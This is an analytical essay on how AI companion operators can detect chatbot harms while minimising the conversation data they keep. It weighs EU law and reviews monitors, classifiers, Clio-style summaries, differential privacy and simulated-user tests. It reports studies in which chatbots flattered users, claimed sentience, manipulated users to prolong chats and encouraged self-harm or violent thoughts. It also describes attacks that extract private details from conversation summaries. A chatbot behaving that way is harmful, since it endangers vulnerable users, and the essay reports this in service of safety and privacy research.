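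When it is unclear how much training data a model will need, PANELFIT's *Data minimization* recommends starting small, watching how accuracy changes as data are added, and collecting more only if necessary. This advice suits an investigation equally well. Staff could read 200 of the medication conversations, and should stop there if the last 100 taught them nothing new.

Even if no lesser measure would work, the operator still has to ask whether the safety benefit justifies the intrusion. That depends on how serious the harm is, how likely the review is to prevent more of it, how many people's conversations the staff will read and how private those conversations are. Stopping advice that could kill someone justifies a good deal of reading, much more than finding out why the chatbot has become slightly too flattering.

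The order matters because people may be tempted to start with the last question, proportionality. Most people would agree that children's lives matter more than privacy, but that doesn't show that the archive protects any children, or that something smaller would protect them less.

The ICO also forbids organisations from collecting data "on the off-chance" that they will be useful, but allows them to prepare for a foreseeable event that may never happen. For example, an employer may record the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, in case of an accident, but not those of all staff. A chatbot operator may be unable to single out a similar group, since any user might be the one the chatbot harms, but it can often identify occasions when the risk is higher. A new model version, a complaint or an alarming reply would each be a reason to keep some conversations for a while.

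Many companion services already store every conversation so that the user can scroll back through it and the chatbot can use it in later conversations. Minimisation still applies when an operator wants to use these transcripts for safety, because necessity is tested separately for each purpose. Biega and Finck write that a company may need an item of data for one purpose and not for another, and may then process it only for the first. Safety staff therefore need their own justification for opening a chat history that was stored for the user, and if she deletes it, the operator needs a separate justification for keeping a copy.

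### Can a broad purpose make everything necessary?

One objection to data minimisation is that it is circular, because the operator writes the purpose that determines how much data is necessary. If an operator says its purpose is to find every harm its chatbot does to anyone, any message might be evidence, so the minimum necessary is all of them. On this view, minimisation limits only operators that state a modest purpose.

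Biega and Finck describe purpose specification as largely an exercise in skilled legal drafting, because a company can meet the requirement by stating almost any legitimate aim precisely. For example, a shop that wants customers' dates of birth could say that it offers astrological recommendations.

The usual reply, that purposes must be specific, is only part of the answer. Regulators do sometimes enforce this requirement. Biega and Finck mention that the Dutch data protection authority acted against Google in 2014 because "the provision of the Google service" was too vague a purpose. "Finding all harm" would presumably also be too vague. But an operator could declare that it wanted to detect "every case in which our chatbot's replies contributed over any period to a user's withdrawal from friends or family". That purpose is quite specific, and it still seems to require keeping everybody's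 conversations, linked together, for years.

Setting a numerical target helps more. If the operator commits to finding, with 95% confidence, any fault that affects one conversation in a thousand, it fixes the point at which it needs no more data. Without a target there may be no such point, because, as Biega and colleagues acknowledge, every additional item of data might improve performance a little. A rule tied to performance would then delete nothing. The operator could still choose a target of 100%, and no formula can rule that out, because how much undetected harm to tolerate is a moral and political judgement.

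A proportionality test avoids this circularity because its result does not depend on how the operator words its purpose. An operator might need every user's transcripts to reach its target and still not be entitled to them, because the target does not justify the burden on users. It would then have to accept a lower target.

### What the EU's highest court decided about keeping everyone's data

The CJEU has considered a version of this problem in a series of cases about laws that required telecoms companies to keep telephone and internet records for the police and security services. The judges asked whether these laws respected fundamental rights. The rulings do not directly settle what an operator may do if it decides for itself to keep conversation logs, because its legal position is different. They are still useful because the governments' purpose was as weighty as any an operator could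 claim.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down an EU directive that required companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records were useful for it, which satisfied the first question of the three-step test. But they objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and that it set no adequate limits on access to the records.

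In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that a state may not order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. The state may order targeted retention, with the targets chosen by objective criteria such as a category of people or a geographical area. It may also have companies preserve data they already hold once there is a suspected offence to investigate. It may order the retention of everyone's data only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is real and either present or foreseeable, and then only for a limited time and under independent review.

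The 2020 judgment also covered software that screened everyone's traffic data for signs of terrorism. The judges regarded this as a serious interference in itself, which suggests that automated scanning can raise a privacy issue even if nobody reads the results. They allowed the screening only when the threat was comparably serious. The OECD's 2024 report highlights that the court also required human control over such systems.

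A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, was more permissive. It was about a French agency that used IP addresses to trace people suspected of sharing copyrighted files. The CJEU allowed the general retention of IP addresses even for ordinary offences, as long as companies stored them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's private life. Across these rulings, the less the data reveal, the more people a retention rule may cover and the less serious its purpose has to be.

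Companion transcripts are at the revealing end of that scale. The records in all three cases excluded the content of people's communications, and in 2014 the judges gave this as one reason the directive had not destroyed the essence of the right to privacy. A law that made operators keep every user's conversations would cover this content, which those laws excluded.

An operator can justify some retention more easily than a police force can, because it cannot arrest anyone, its users chose the service, and it is looking mainly for its own chatbot's mistakes. These differences do less to justify a complete archive. The judges objected mainly to keeping data on people who had no connection to the problem, and most companion users, on most days, have no connection to any fault in the chatbot.

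An operator could target retention fairly naturally here by keeping conversations that users report, conversations in which software flags a reply, and conversations from the days after a change to the model. A random sample fits the court's categories less well because it includes people for no reason connected with them. But it exposes only a few thousand people, rather than the millions in an archive, and the judges were not considering anything like it. A sample of that size would probably be proportionate for finding faults if names were removed and access was restricted.

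## Which harms can be seen only in stored conversations

A random sample of conversations will reveal only some of the harm a chatbot does. A reply that explains how to self-harm is plainly harmful on its own, but a user's growing dependence on a companion may be visible only over two months or more of chats. An operator that says it needs "the logs" to detect harm should be able to name the harm and the smallest record that would reveal it.

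| Where the harm shows | Example | Smallest record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| In one message | The chatbot gives instructions for self-harm | The reply and the message before it |
| In one session | Sexual role-play escalates by small steps | The session, until it ends |
| Over weeks | A user grows dependent, or the chatbot keeps confirming a delusion | One user's sessions, linked together, or labels taken from them |
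| Across many users | A model update makes bad replies more common | A sample of conversations, or counts, from before and after |
| After a complaint or a death | A family asks what the chatbot told their daughter | That user's conversations, as far back as the complaint goes |

### One message or one session

A live check can catch a chatbot giving explicit self-harm instructions, so an operator doesn't need an archive to detect them. The operator may want to keep the exchange for a while to find out why the chatbot answered that way, but that justifies keeping only the conversations that went wrong.

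Escalation within a session is harder to catch because each step may look much like the one before, so the software has to check the whole session. The app already has that text, since it must resend the earlier messages each time the model answers a new one. It can discard its working copy when the session ends.

Safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer, though the evidence for this is patchy. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, and so were messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient. Moore and colleagues allow that the safeguards may have worn down, but also that people who fall in love with a chatbot may keep talking to it for longer.

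OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected as likely to go wrong. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and the result is weak evidence about companion apps that run on other models.

Very long sessions seem to be uncommon, at least among teenagers on ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% of them chat continuously for more than three hours, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An operator worried about long sessions could check those more closely and not review the rest.

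### Harms that take weeks to appear

Moore and colleagues studied logs containing 391,562 messages. They defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior and had a language model apply them to every message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

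These rates describe people who had already come to serious harm. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how common such spirals are, or how often a chatbot behaves the same way with someone who comes to no harm.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft built software that looks for eight risky behaviours in a chatbot's replies, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging the user to replace people with the chatbot. The software flagged 14.9% of replies in logs from the same group of harmed users and 1.5% in a random sample of ordinary chats. Some of that gap may come from differences between the chatbots, since the ordinary chats were with older models.

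In the harmed users' logs, the flags were clustered. After a chatbot told a user that it needed her company, its next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to do the same. Akpinar and colleagues stress that a single flag is not evidence of harm, because the same affectionate sentence may be harmless to one person and damaging to another, so they want to follow the pattern over time.

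An operator may not need to keep the text of conversations to follow a pattern. The language model in the delusion study labeled each message with only the three before it as context, and the researchers found patterns in those labels. An operator could in principle keep the labels and delete the words. The labels would still be sensitive data about an identifiable person, and they can only record harms that somebody has already thought of. Moore and colleagues had to read the conversations to work out what to look for, and they went through 53 possible codes before settling on 28.

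There is therefore a good case for keeping some complete histories to discover new kinds of harm, but a much weaker one for keeping everyone's to track known kinds. The researchers produced their list from the logs of only 19 people, who had chosen to share them.

The other main source of evidence on long-term use is *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of companion transcripts. The researchers started with 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users. They removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected with the user's real life, which left 47 Replika and 98 Character.AI transcripts. They then added 386 transcripts from a controlled study in which 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

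They sorted users' messages into five types, such as inner distress or a request for help, and chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or a referral. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. When users expressed inner distress, Replika mostly asked questions, while GPT-4.1 was far more likely than either companion app to give advice. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its transcripts came from 112 different characters.

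The four-week study is more directly relevant to retention. When users were in inner distress, the chance that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The model also increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. The mix of users' messages did not detectably change, so it probably doesn't explain the drift. A reviewer who read only first-week conversations would have missed these changes.

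It is unclear whether the drift harmed anyone. Chu and colleagues measured replies, not users' wellbeing, and sending a distressed person to outside help may well be the right thing to do. They had four weeks of data only for GPT-4.1 with minimal instructions, so the study can't show whether replies on the two companion apps drift in the same way.

Chu and colleagues found the drift by pooling all the participants' conversations for each week and comparing the weeks. An operator could do much the same with a sample of unnamed conversations, each marked with how long the user had been on the service. But some people leave, so the users still there in week four may differ from those who tried the app in week one. To tell whether the chatbot or its mix of users has changed, the operator needs linked records for at least some users, which volunteers could provide.

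### How common these conversations are

The rarer a harm is, the more conversations an operator has to check to find it. The most detailed company figures are still the ones OpenAI published in October 2025, which estimate how often ChatGPT users show signs of three problems:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
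| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the percentages can't be added together.

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. If the 2025 rate still held, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in any week.

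OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the rates significantly. A weekly rate also can't show whether the same people are in trouble every week. With a constant set of users, 0.15% a week could mean 0.15% of them over a year if the same people are affected every week, or nearly 8% if different people are. To find out, an operator would need to link each user's flags over time, but it would not need the transcripts.

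Outsiders have even less information. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm contain a reply that encourages it or fails to discourage it. They found no public source with complete data on how many conversations about suicide or self-harm take place or how many contain such replies.

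Public incident databases, which rely on news reports, contain very few cases of the problem. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's database, Mengesha and colleagues found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Using OpenAI's rates, web traffic and user numbers, they roughly estimated that conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with poor replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share with poor replies fell.

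Those totals may be much too high. The estimate bases its rate of poor replies on OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations, and OpenAI says error rates on those tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The estimate also assumes that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT, which is doubtful for companion apps.

The public doesn't know how many conversations involve suicide or how often the chatbot answers badly. An operator could publish these counts without archiving every conversation, by classifying conversations as they happen and adding up the results. It would need to keep some transcripts to check that the classifier was right.

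### How large a sample has to be

If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of about 300,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case (the 3/*p* rule). On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that is 3% of one day's traffic. The rarity of a fault is therefore a poor reason to keep every conversation.

Staff could not read 300,000 conversations, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A bigger archive would not help a team like the one described in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

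Software would have to screen the conversations before staff read any. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, staff would have about 3,000 to read, with perhaps three real cases among them. The operator could delete the other 297,000 or so immediately. One or two cases might not be enough to explain the fault. The operator would need to check a million conversations to expect ten cases, which is still a small fraction of a month's traffic.

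An operator needs more data to detect that an update has made a fault more common. If the rate doubles from one conversation in 1,000 to two, the operator needs roughly 23,500 conversations from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate doubles from one in 100,000, it needs about 2.4 million from each period. For faults that rare, an operator would do better to run software over all its traffic and keep only the counts.

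If the operator improves its classifier after the update, it can no longer compare the new counts with the old ones. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own future measurements. Keeping a modest sample of older conversations, without names, would let staff run the new classifier on both periods. This seems to be one of the better arguments for keeping ordinary transcripts beyond a few days, though it supports keeping thousands rather than all of them.

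To detect harms that build up over weeks, the operator has to sample people rather than single conversations. If one user in 1,000 became dependent on the chatbot, the operator would need about 3,000 users' linked histories for the same 95% chance of including at least one of them. This is far more intrusive for each person sampled than reading a single conversation, though it still leaves out almost everyone on a large service. The real rate of dependence is unknown, so the required sample size is also unknown.

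### How often a safety score is wrong

Finding the users who are in danger means checking everyone, and most of the people an operator flags may be fine.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.1%, or 1,000, are at risk. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. It therefore flags 900 people who are at risk and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000 users, or 9,990 people. Only about 8% of the 10,890 people flagged are at risk.

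OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but gives no figures for either. The share of flagged people who are at risk depends heavily on specificity. At 99.9% specificity, it would be nearly half.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Showing a helpline to 9,990 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but keeping their full histories with a label that wrongly marks them as suicidal is a serious intrusion. If Character.AI's classifier was similar to this one, most of the risk scores in its archive were wrong.

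False alarms give the operator a reason to keep flagged text briefly, since a reviewer can't correct a flag without seeing what prompted it. Once the reviewer has cleared someone, the operator should delete both the text and the score.

Repeated checks increase the number of users who are falsely flagged. If the classifier ran every week and its errors were independent, a user who was never at risk would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so the true figure would be lower, but a policy of keeping every flagged user's history could still grow into a nearly full archive.

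An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several warning signs before it acts, but this requires some kind of stored history and delays help for someone who discloses a crisis for the first time. ChatGPT's alerts to parents may work this way. In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested them with more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but no alert came from these accounts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour, and that the only four alerts the testers received were for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

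An OpenAI spokesperson offered another explanation, saying that alerts can take hours to start working on newly linked accounts and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Fowler replies that alerts also failed well after that window. The older accounts differed from the new ones in more than their history, so the tests don't establish how the system works. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that the public does not know how often the alerts fail or how long they take to arrive.

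### After a complaint or a death

Some harms come to light only when someone asks about a particular person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend but confided them to ChatGPT. Nobody close to her could have complained while she was alive, because nobody knew. A live check might have recognised what she wrote, but only the stored conversations can show how the chatbot answered her over time.

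A random sample is almost useless when a family asks about one person, because an operator that keeps one conversation in a hundred will probably have little or nothing from that person. This is the strongest argument for keeping full transcripts, and it applies to every user, since no one can tell in advance whose family will need them.

The operator may not need its own safety archive, because the chat history that many services already store for users may be enough. All 19 logs in the delusion study came from users or their relatives, some of them through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots. If someone complains while the history still exists, the operator can preserve it then.

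This fails when the user has deleted her history, or when her family can't get into the account. A person in distress may delete conversations out of shame, and a teenager may do so to hide them from a parent. An operator that kept a secret copy of everything would catch these cases, but it would also override every other user who wanted their conversations deleted. A short delay before deletion becomes final would catch some of them and interfere much less with users' choices.

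The right length for the delay depends on how soon people complain after a harmful conversation. There seems to be no public data on this, but operators receive the complaints and could measure the interval. An operator that wants to keep every transcript for years in case a family comes forward should be able to show how often families have come forward that late.

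## Ways to monitor for harm without keeping full transcripts

An operator that deletes most of its transcripts can still look for harm by checking messages as they arrive, storing labels or counts instead of the text, or studying conversations that don't come from its ordinary customers. None of these methods catches everything, and some create new personal data that the operator has to justify keeping.

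### Checking each exchange as it happens

Live detection needs no archive, but it has to recognise harm as it happens. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) tested SHIELD, a supervisor built from an ordinary language model with special instructions. It reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then either lets the reply pass or adds a warning. The instructions describe five problems: over-attachment, violations of consent and boundaries, role-play of abuse or crime, emotional manipulation to prolong a chat, and encouragement to withdraw from other people.

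The researchers had language models write 100 prompts, 90 about these problems and 10 plain technical questions, and sent them to five language models that were current in 2025. One researcher, who has worked as a psychotherapist, judged the 498 replies and found 64 (12.9%) inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those, leaving 26 inappropriate replies (5.2% of the total) unflagged. It also flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable replies that it checked.

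In a test its own developers wrote, SHIELD caught 59% of the replies that one person judged to be bad. The study did not measure whether warnings change what users do. On a real service, where perhaps one reply in a hundred is harmful, about nine in ten alarms would be false at these error rates.

The operator can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed replies. When Ben-Zion and colleagues cut the instructions down to the names of the five problems, false alarms fell by about half, but the bad replies that SHIELD missed now made up 9.0% of all replies. Ready-made moderation software did much worse. Llama Guard 4, a model that Meta trained to spot unsafe content, caught none of the inappropriate replies. Such software mostly targets things like hate speech and weapons advice, so it can miss a chatbot that is possessive but polite.

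SHIELD's test used single exchanges, which is a serious limit for a companion. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions to simulated users in dialogues of one, three, five or seven turns. On average, the harmful behaviour they were testing for appeared in 9.8% of the one-turn dialogues and 28.1% of the seven-turn dialogues. Of the seven-turn dialogues that contained it, only 16% had it in the first reply.

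These figures show that a test of first replies misses most of the failures. They don't show that safeguards weaken as a dialogue goes on, because a longer dialogue gives a chatbot more chances to fail. If every reply had carried the same independent 9.8% risk, more than half of the seven-turn dialogues would have included a failure.

Liao and colleagues used the failures to train CompanionGuard, a detector that reads the latest reply and the conversation before it. On a 100-point scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 78 on controlling behaviour, 46 on manipulation and 24 on disregard for the user. Two existing detectors scored zero on all three, even after the researchers gave them the same list of harms.

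This kind of detector can catch a role-play that escalates within a session, but not a chatbot that has been disparaging a user's friends for two months.

### Checking only the chatbot's replies

An operator can reduce the intrusion further by ignoring what users write. Akpinar and colleagues built a detector for eight risky behaviours that reads only the chatbot's replies. A simple statistical model screens every reply, and a language model then judges the likely cases. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were right and it found 76% of the true cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. In ordinary chats, the screening step cut the language model's work by 97%, so checking every reply on a large service is probably affordable.

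This method can misclassify role-play as deception. When the researchers ran a language model on Replika excerpts without the screening step, it flagged 27% of replies as claims to have a body. Most of those replies contained stage directions, such as a character reaching out a hand. Companion apps are full of such narration, so a detector that treats it all as deception would be useless.

Akpinar and colleagues make four recommendations for privacy:

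- Measure the chatbot's replies, not the user.
- Test the detector on synthetic and outside data, so that staff don't routinely read customers' chats.
- Encrypt the results, restrict access to them, and keep them only as long as the stated monitoring purpose requires.
- Do not treat a detection as evidence of harm to a particular user or use it to judge her.

These methods fit the Fair Information Practices well, especially the last one, which amounts to functional separation. With the second, a detector's probabilities may not carry over to a new service, as the researchers partly acknowledge. An operator that never looked at its own traffic wouldn't know how often its detector failed, but it could find out by having staff read the chats of a small number of users who agreed to this.

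The larger weakness is that many replies are harmful only because of what the user has just written. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with simulated users. Of Replika's supportive replies, 72% were harmful when the simulated user had just announced a dangerous intention, compared with 14% when the user had expressed a harmful belief. One simulated user described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, and Replika replied, "I'll support you and help you keep this going," which could seem harmless without the user's message.

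Checking only the chatbot's replies therefore works for monitoring its claims about itself and its clingy behavior toward the user. It will often miss the chatbot agreeing with a dangerous plan, and it can't detect that a user is suicidal if the chatbot changed the subject. The replies also aren't anonymous. A companion tends to repeat what the user has told it, so an operator that keeps only the replies still holds a good deal of personal information about the user.

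### Replacing past text with a running score

An operator can follow a known pattern over weeks from stored labels, and it can reduce those labels to a single running score. Suppose that after each session a classifier records 1 if the chatbot discouraged the user from seeing her friends and 0 if it didn't. The operator then updates one number and deletes the text:

new score = 0.9 × old score + latest result

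Each session counts a little less as time passes. If the classifier flags every session, the score climbs towards 10, and if the flags stop, it falls back towards zero. A single flagged session raises it only slightly. The score therefore reflects whether risky behavior persists, which a live check on a single session can't measure. Akpinar and colleagues found that risky replies cluster together, which supports looking at persistence, though nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm.

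A single score can also hide important differences between users' histories. A user whose bad spell is over, with ten flagged sessions in a row followed by ten clean ones, has a score of about 2.3. A user who may be slowly losing her friends, with one session in four flagged indefinitely, has a score that moves between 2.1 and 2.9. Weekly counts for each of eight behaviours would tell these users apart. This would mean storing 416 numbers a year for each user, and none of what they wrote.

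Scores can't be more reliable than the classifier that produces them, and nobody can check them once the text is deleted. If an operator discovers that its classifier mistook a character's scripted jealousy for manipulation, it can reset the old scores but can't correct them. If a user disputes her score, neither she nor the operator can cite the conversation as evidence.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. If a high score leads to human review or account restrictions, the operator should keep the most recent flagged text until someone has checked it.

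The operator may not need to score each user to find faults in the chatbot. It can calculate the same score for each character or model version and learn which characters are possessive, without building a file on the people who talk to them. The operator has a reason to score a particular user only if it wants to help her.

### Summarising many conversations at once

Labels and scores track harms that somebody has already defined. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the system works in five steps:

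1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. The researchers call each answer a facet.
2. Software converts one of the facets into an embedding and groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A language model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private information.
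5. Another model audits the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

Staff see only the surviving summaries, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic chats with known topics, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. They also checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

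A companion operator could use such a system to notice, for example, that dozens of characters had started asking users for money. In the first step, the model would have to record how the chatbot behaved. If it records only what the user wanted, the system will group conversations by topic and reveal little about the chatbot's behavior.

Clio can also expose gaps in other safeguards. In one group of conversations involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged only 31%. The researchers considered this a likely failure to detect harmful content. Companion services routinely handle this kind of role-play.

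Clio's third step deliberately removes small groups, so it can't detect rare harms, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is no use for finding a single extreme case. Clio also needs the full conversations when it runs. It limits who reads them, and an operator that ran it every night could delete the text the next morning, but Clio does not itself reduce what the operator collects.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final audit, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that this separate version exists and that a small number of authorised staff can see its results. The changes make sense because the steps that protect individuals also prevent staff from finding an offender. But an operator could describe either version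 as "privacy-preserving analysis", so it should tell users which one it runs.

### What happened when researchers attacked the summaries

Mehta (2026) measured how easily summaries of grouped conversations repeat private details in *CanaryBench*. He made 3,000 synthetic conversations and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Under 3% of all the planted strings leaked, because each summary quoted only a few conversations, but one leaked address is enough to expose somebody.

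A minimum group size of 25, together with software that blacked out identifiers, reduced the leaks to zero but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The test was fairly easy for the blackout software because Mehta had given it patterns that matched the planted strings. Real conversations are harder to anonymise. CanaryBench did not test Clio, which writes new summaries rather than quoting.

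In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. They assumed a determined outsider who could add conversations to the data and read the resulting summaries, and who already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In a run of about 1,000 chats, this attacker learned the target's disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when a disease appeared in a summary.

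That figure came from a version of Clio running on Qwen, a Chinese family of models. The rate was 17% with Anthropic's Claude models, for which the company designed Clio's instructions. It fell to 2% in a run of 100,000 chats, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Across four families of models, the final audit flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, outside testers engaged by Anthropic reported in 2026 that they could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an attacker who adds conversations, and that giving outside researchers access to Clio makes such attacks more plausible. They haven't shown that anyone has attacked the live system this way, but even a 2% success rate would expose some users.

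This attack depends on reading the summaries, so an operator that keeps them inside the company is much less exposed to it. That operator should worry more about the facets from the first step. In the same study, they revealed the disease in 39% to 73% of the test chats before any attack, depending on the model, despite instructions to remove personal information. A companion operator that deleted its transcripts but archived the facets would still have a large store of health data.

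### Differential privacy

The protections in Clio are rules of thumb that seem to work until somebody finds a way around them. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a project at Google, use the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and for any set of possible results E,

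Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding a conversation can raise the probability of a given result by at most about 11%. Anyone who reads the published result therefore learns almost nothing about whether a particular conversation was in the data.

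The usual way to make a count differentially private is to add a random whole number, positive or negative. The probability of adding a number *k* is proportional to e^(−ε|*k*|), so small errors are the most likely. At ε = 0.1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 14 and is within 30 of zero about 95% of the time.

Suppose that in one month a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 900 conversations and gave dangerous advice about a particular drug in 3. The published self-harm count will usually fall between 870 and 930, which is accurate enough to track a trend. The published drug-advice count will usually fall between −27 and 33, and about 39% of the time it will be zero or less, so a reader couldn't tell three cases from none.

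An operator could choose ε = 1, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4 and makes a count of 3 roughly visible. This weakens the guarantee, since one conversation can now change a probability by a factor of 2.7. Differential privacy lets an operator measure how often a chatbot does harm, but not find and help the people harmed. Even an exact count would not identify the three people who received the advice, and a method that revealed enough to help one of them would break the guarantee that each person's presence is undetectable.

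Companion users come back every day, but the guarantee in Urania covers only single conversations. If a user has 30 conversations in a month, each protected at ε = 0.1, the combined limit is ε = 3, which allows a twentyfold change in probability. The operator can avoid much of this increase by counting users instead of conversations, so that nobody adds more than one to a month's total. Repeated publication still weakens the protection, and twelve monthly counts at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1.2 over a year.

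Urania applies the idea to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it counts their sizes. A language model then picks keywords for each conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations.

A language model often rated Urania's summaries above those of a similar system without the guarantee, but both scored very low on average. Urania's measure of topic coverage fell from 0.72 at the loosest privacy setting to 0.08 at the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, the total ε across all steps was about 5, far above 0.1.

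Annamalai and colleagues found that their attack worked less well against Urania than against Clio. With ε set at 25, the attacker's confident guesses about Urania were right 15% to 51% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. The researchers chose this loose privacy setting for the comparison and do not think it is adequate for real use.

Differential privacy seems best suited to helping a companion-AI operator publish the simple rates that outsiders now lack. It protects the published figures, but Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the risks of collecting all the conversations in one place. An operator therefore can't justify keeping transcripts by adding noise to its monthly reports.

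### Simulated users

An operator can also look for faults without using any customer's words by having one language model play the user and another play the companion. Juneja and Lomidze created nine simulated users with conditions such as depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress. One was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions, and a second model checked each message to keep the simulated user in character.

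The personas first made small talk with Replika, so that it would not treat them as strangers, and then went through 25 risky scenarios. In 1,674 exchanges, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. In the same test on Character.ai, 35.7% of replies were harmful. A language model labelled the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 87% of a sample.

The breakdown by situation is more useful than the totals. Replika gave no harmful replies when a persona spoke of active suicidal thoughts, but 62.5% of its replies were harmful when a persona with an eating disorder planned to make up for eating. An operator could act on these results without reading any customer's chats. Outsiders can run such tests too, since Juneja and Lomidze needed only ordinary paid accounts on Replika.

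The choice of users biases these rates. The researchers deliberately picked people at high risk and steered them towards dangerous subjects. Liao and colleagues also instructed their simulated users to pressure the companion. They tried several models in the role of the user and chose the one that drew out the most failures. Their 28.1% therefore measures how companions hold up under pressure, not the share of real conversations that go wrong.

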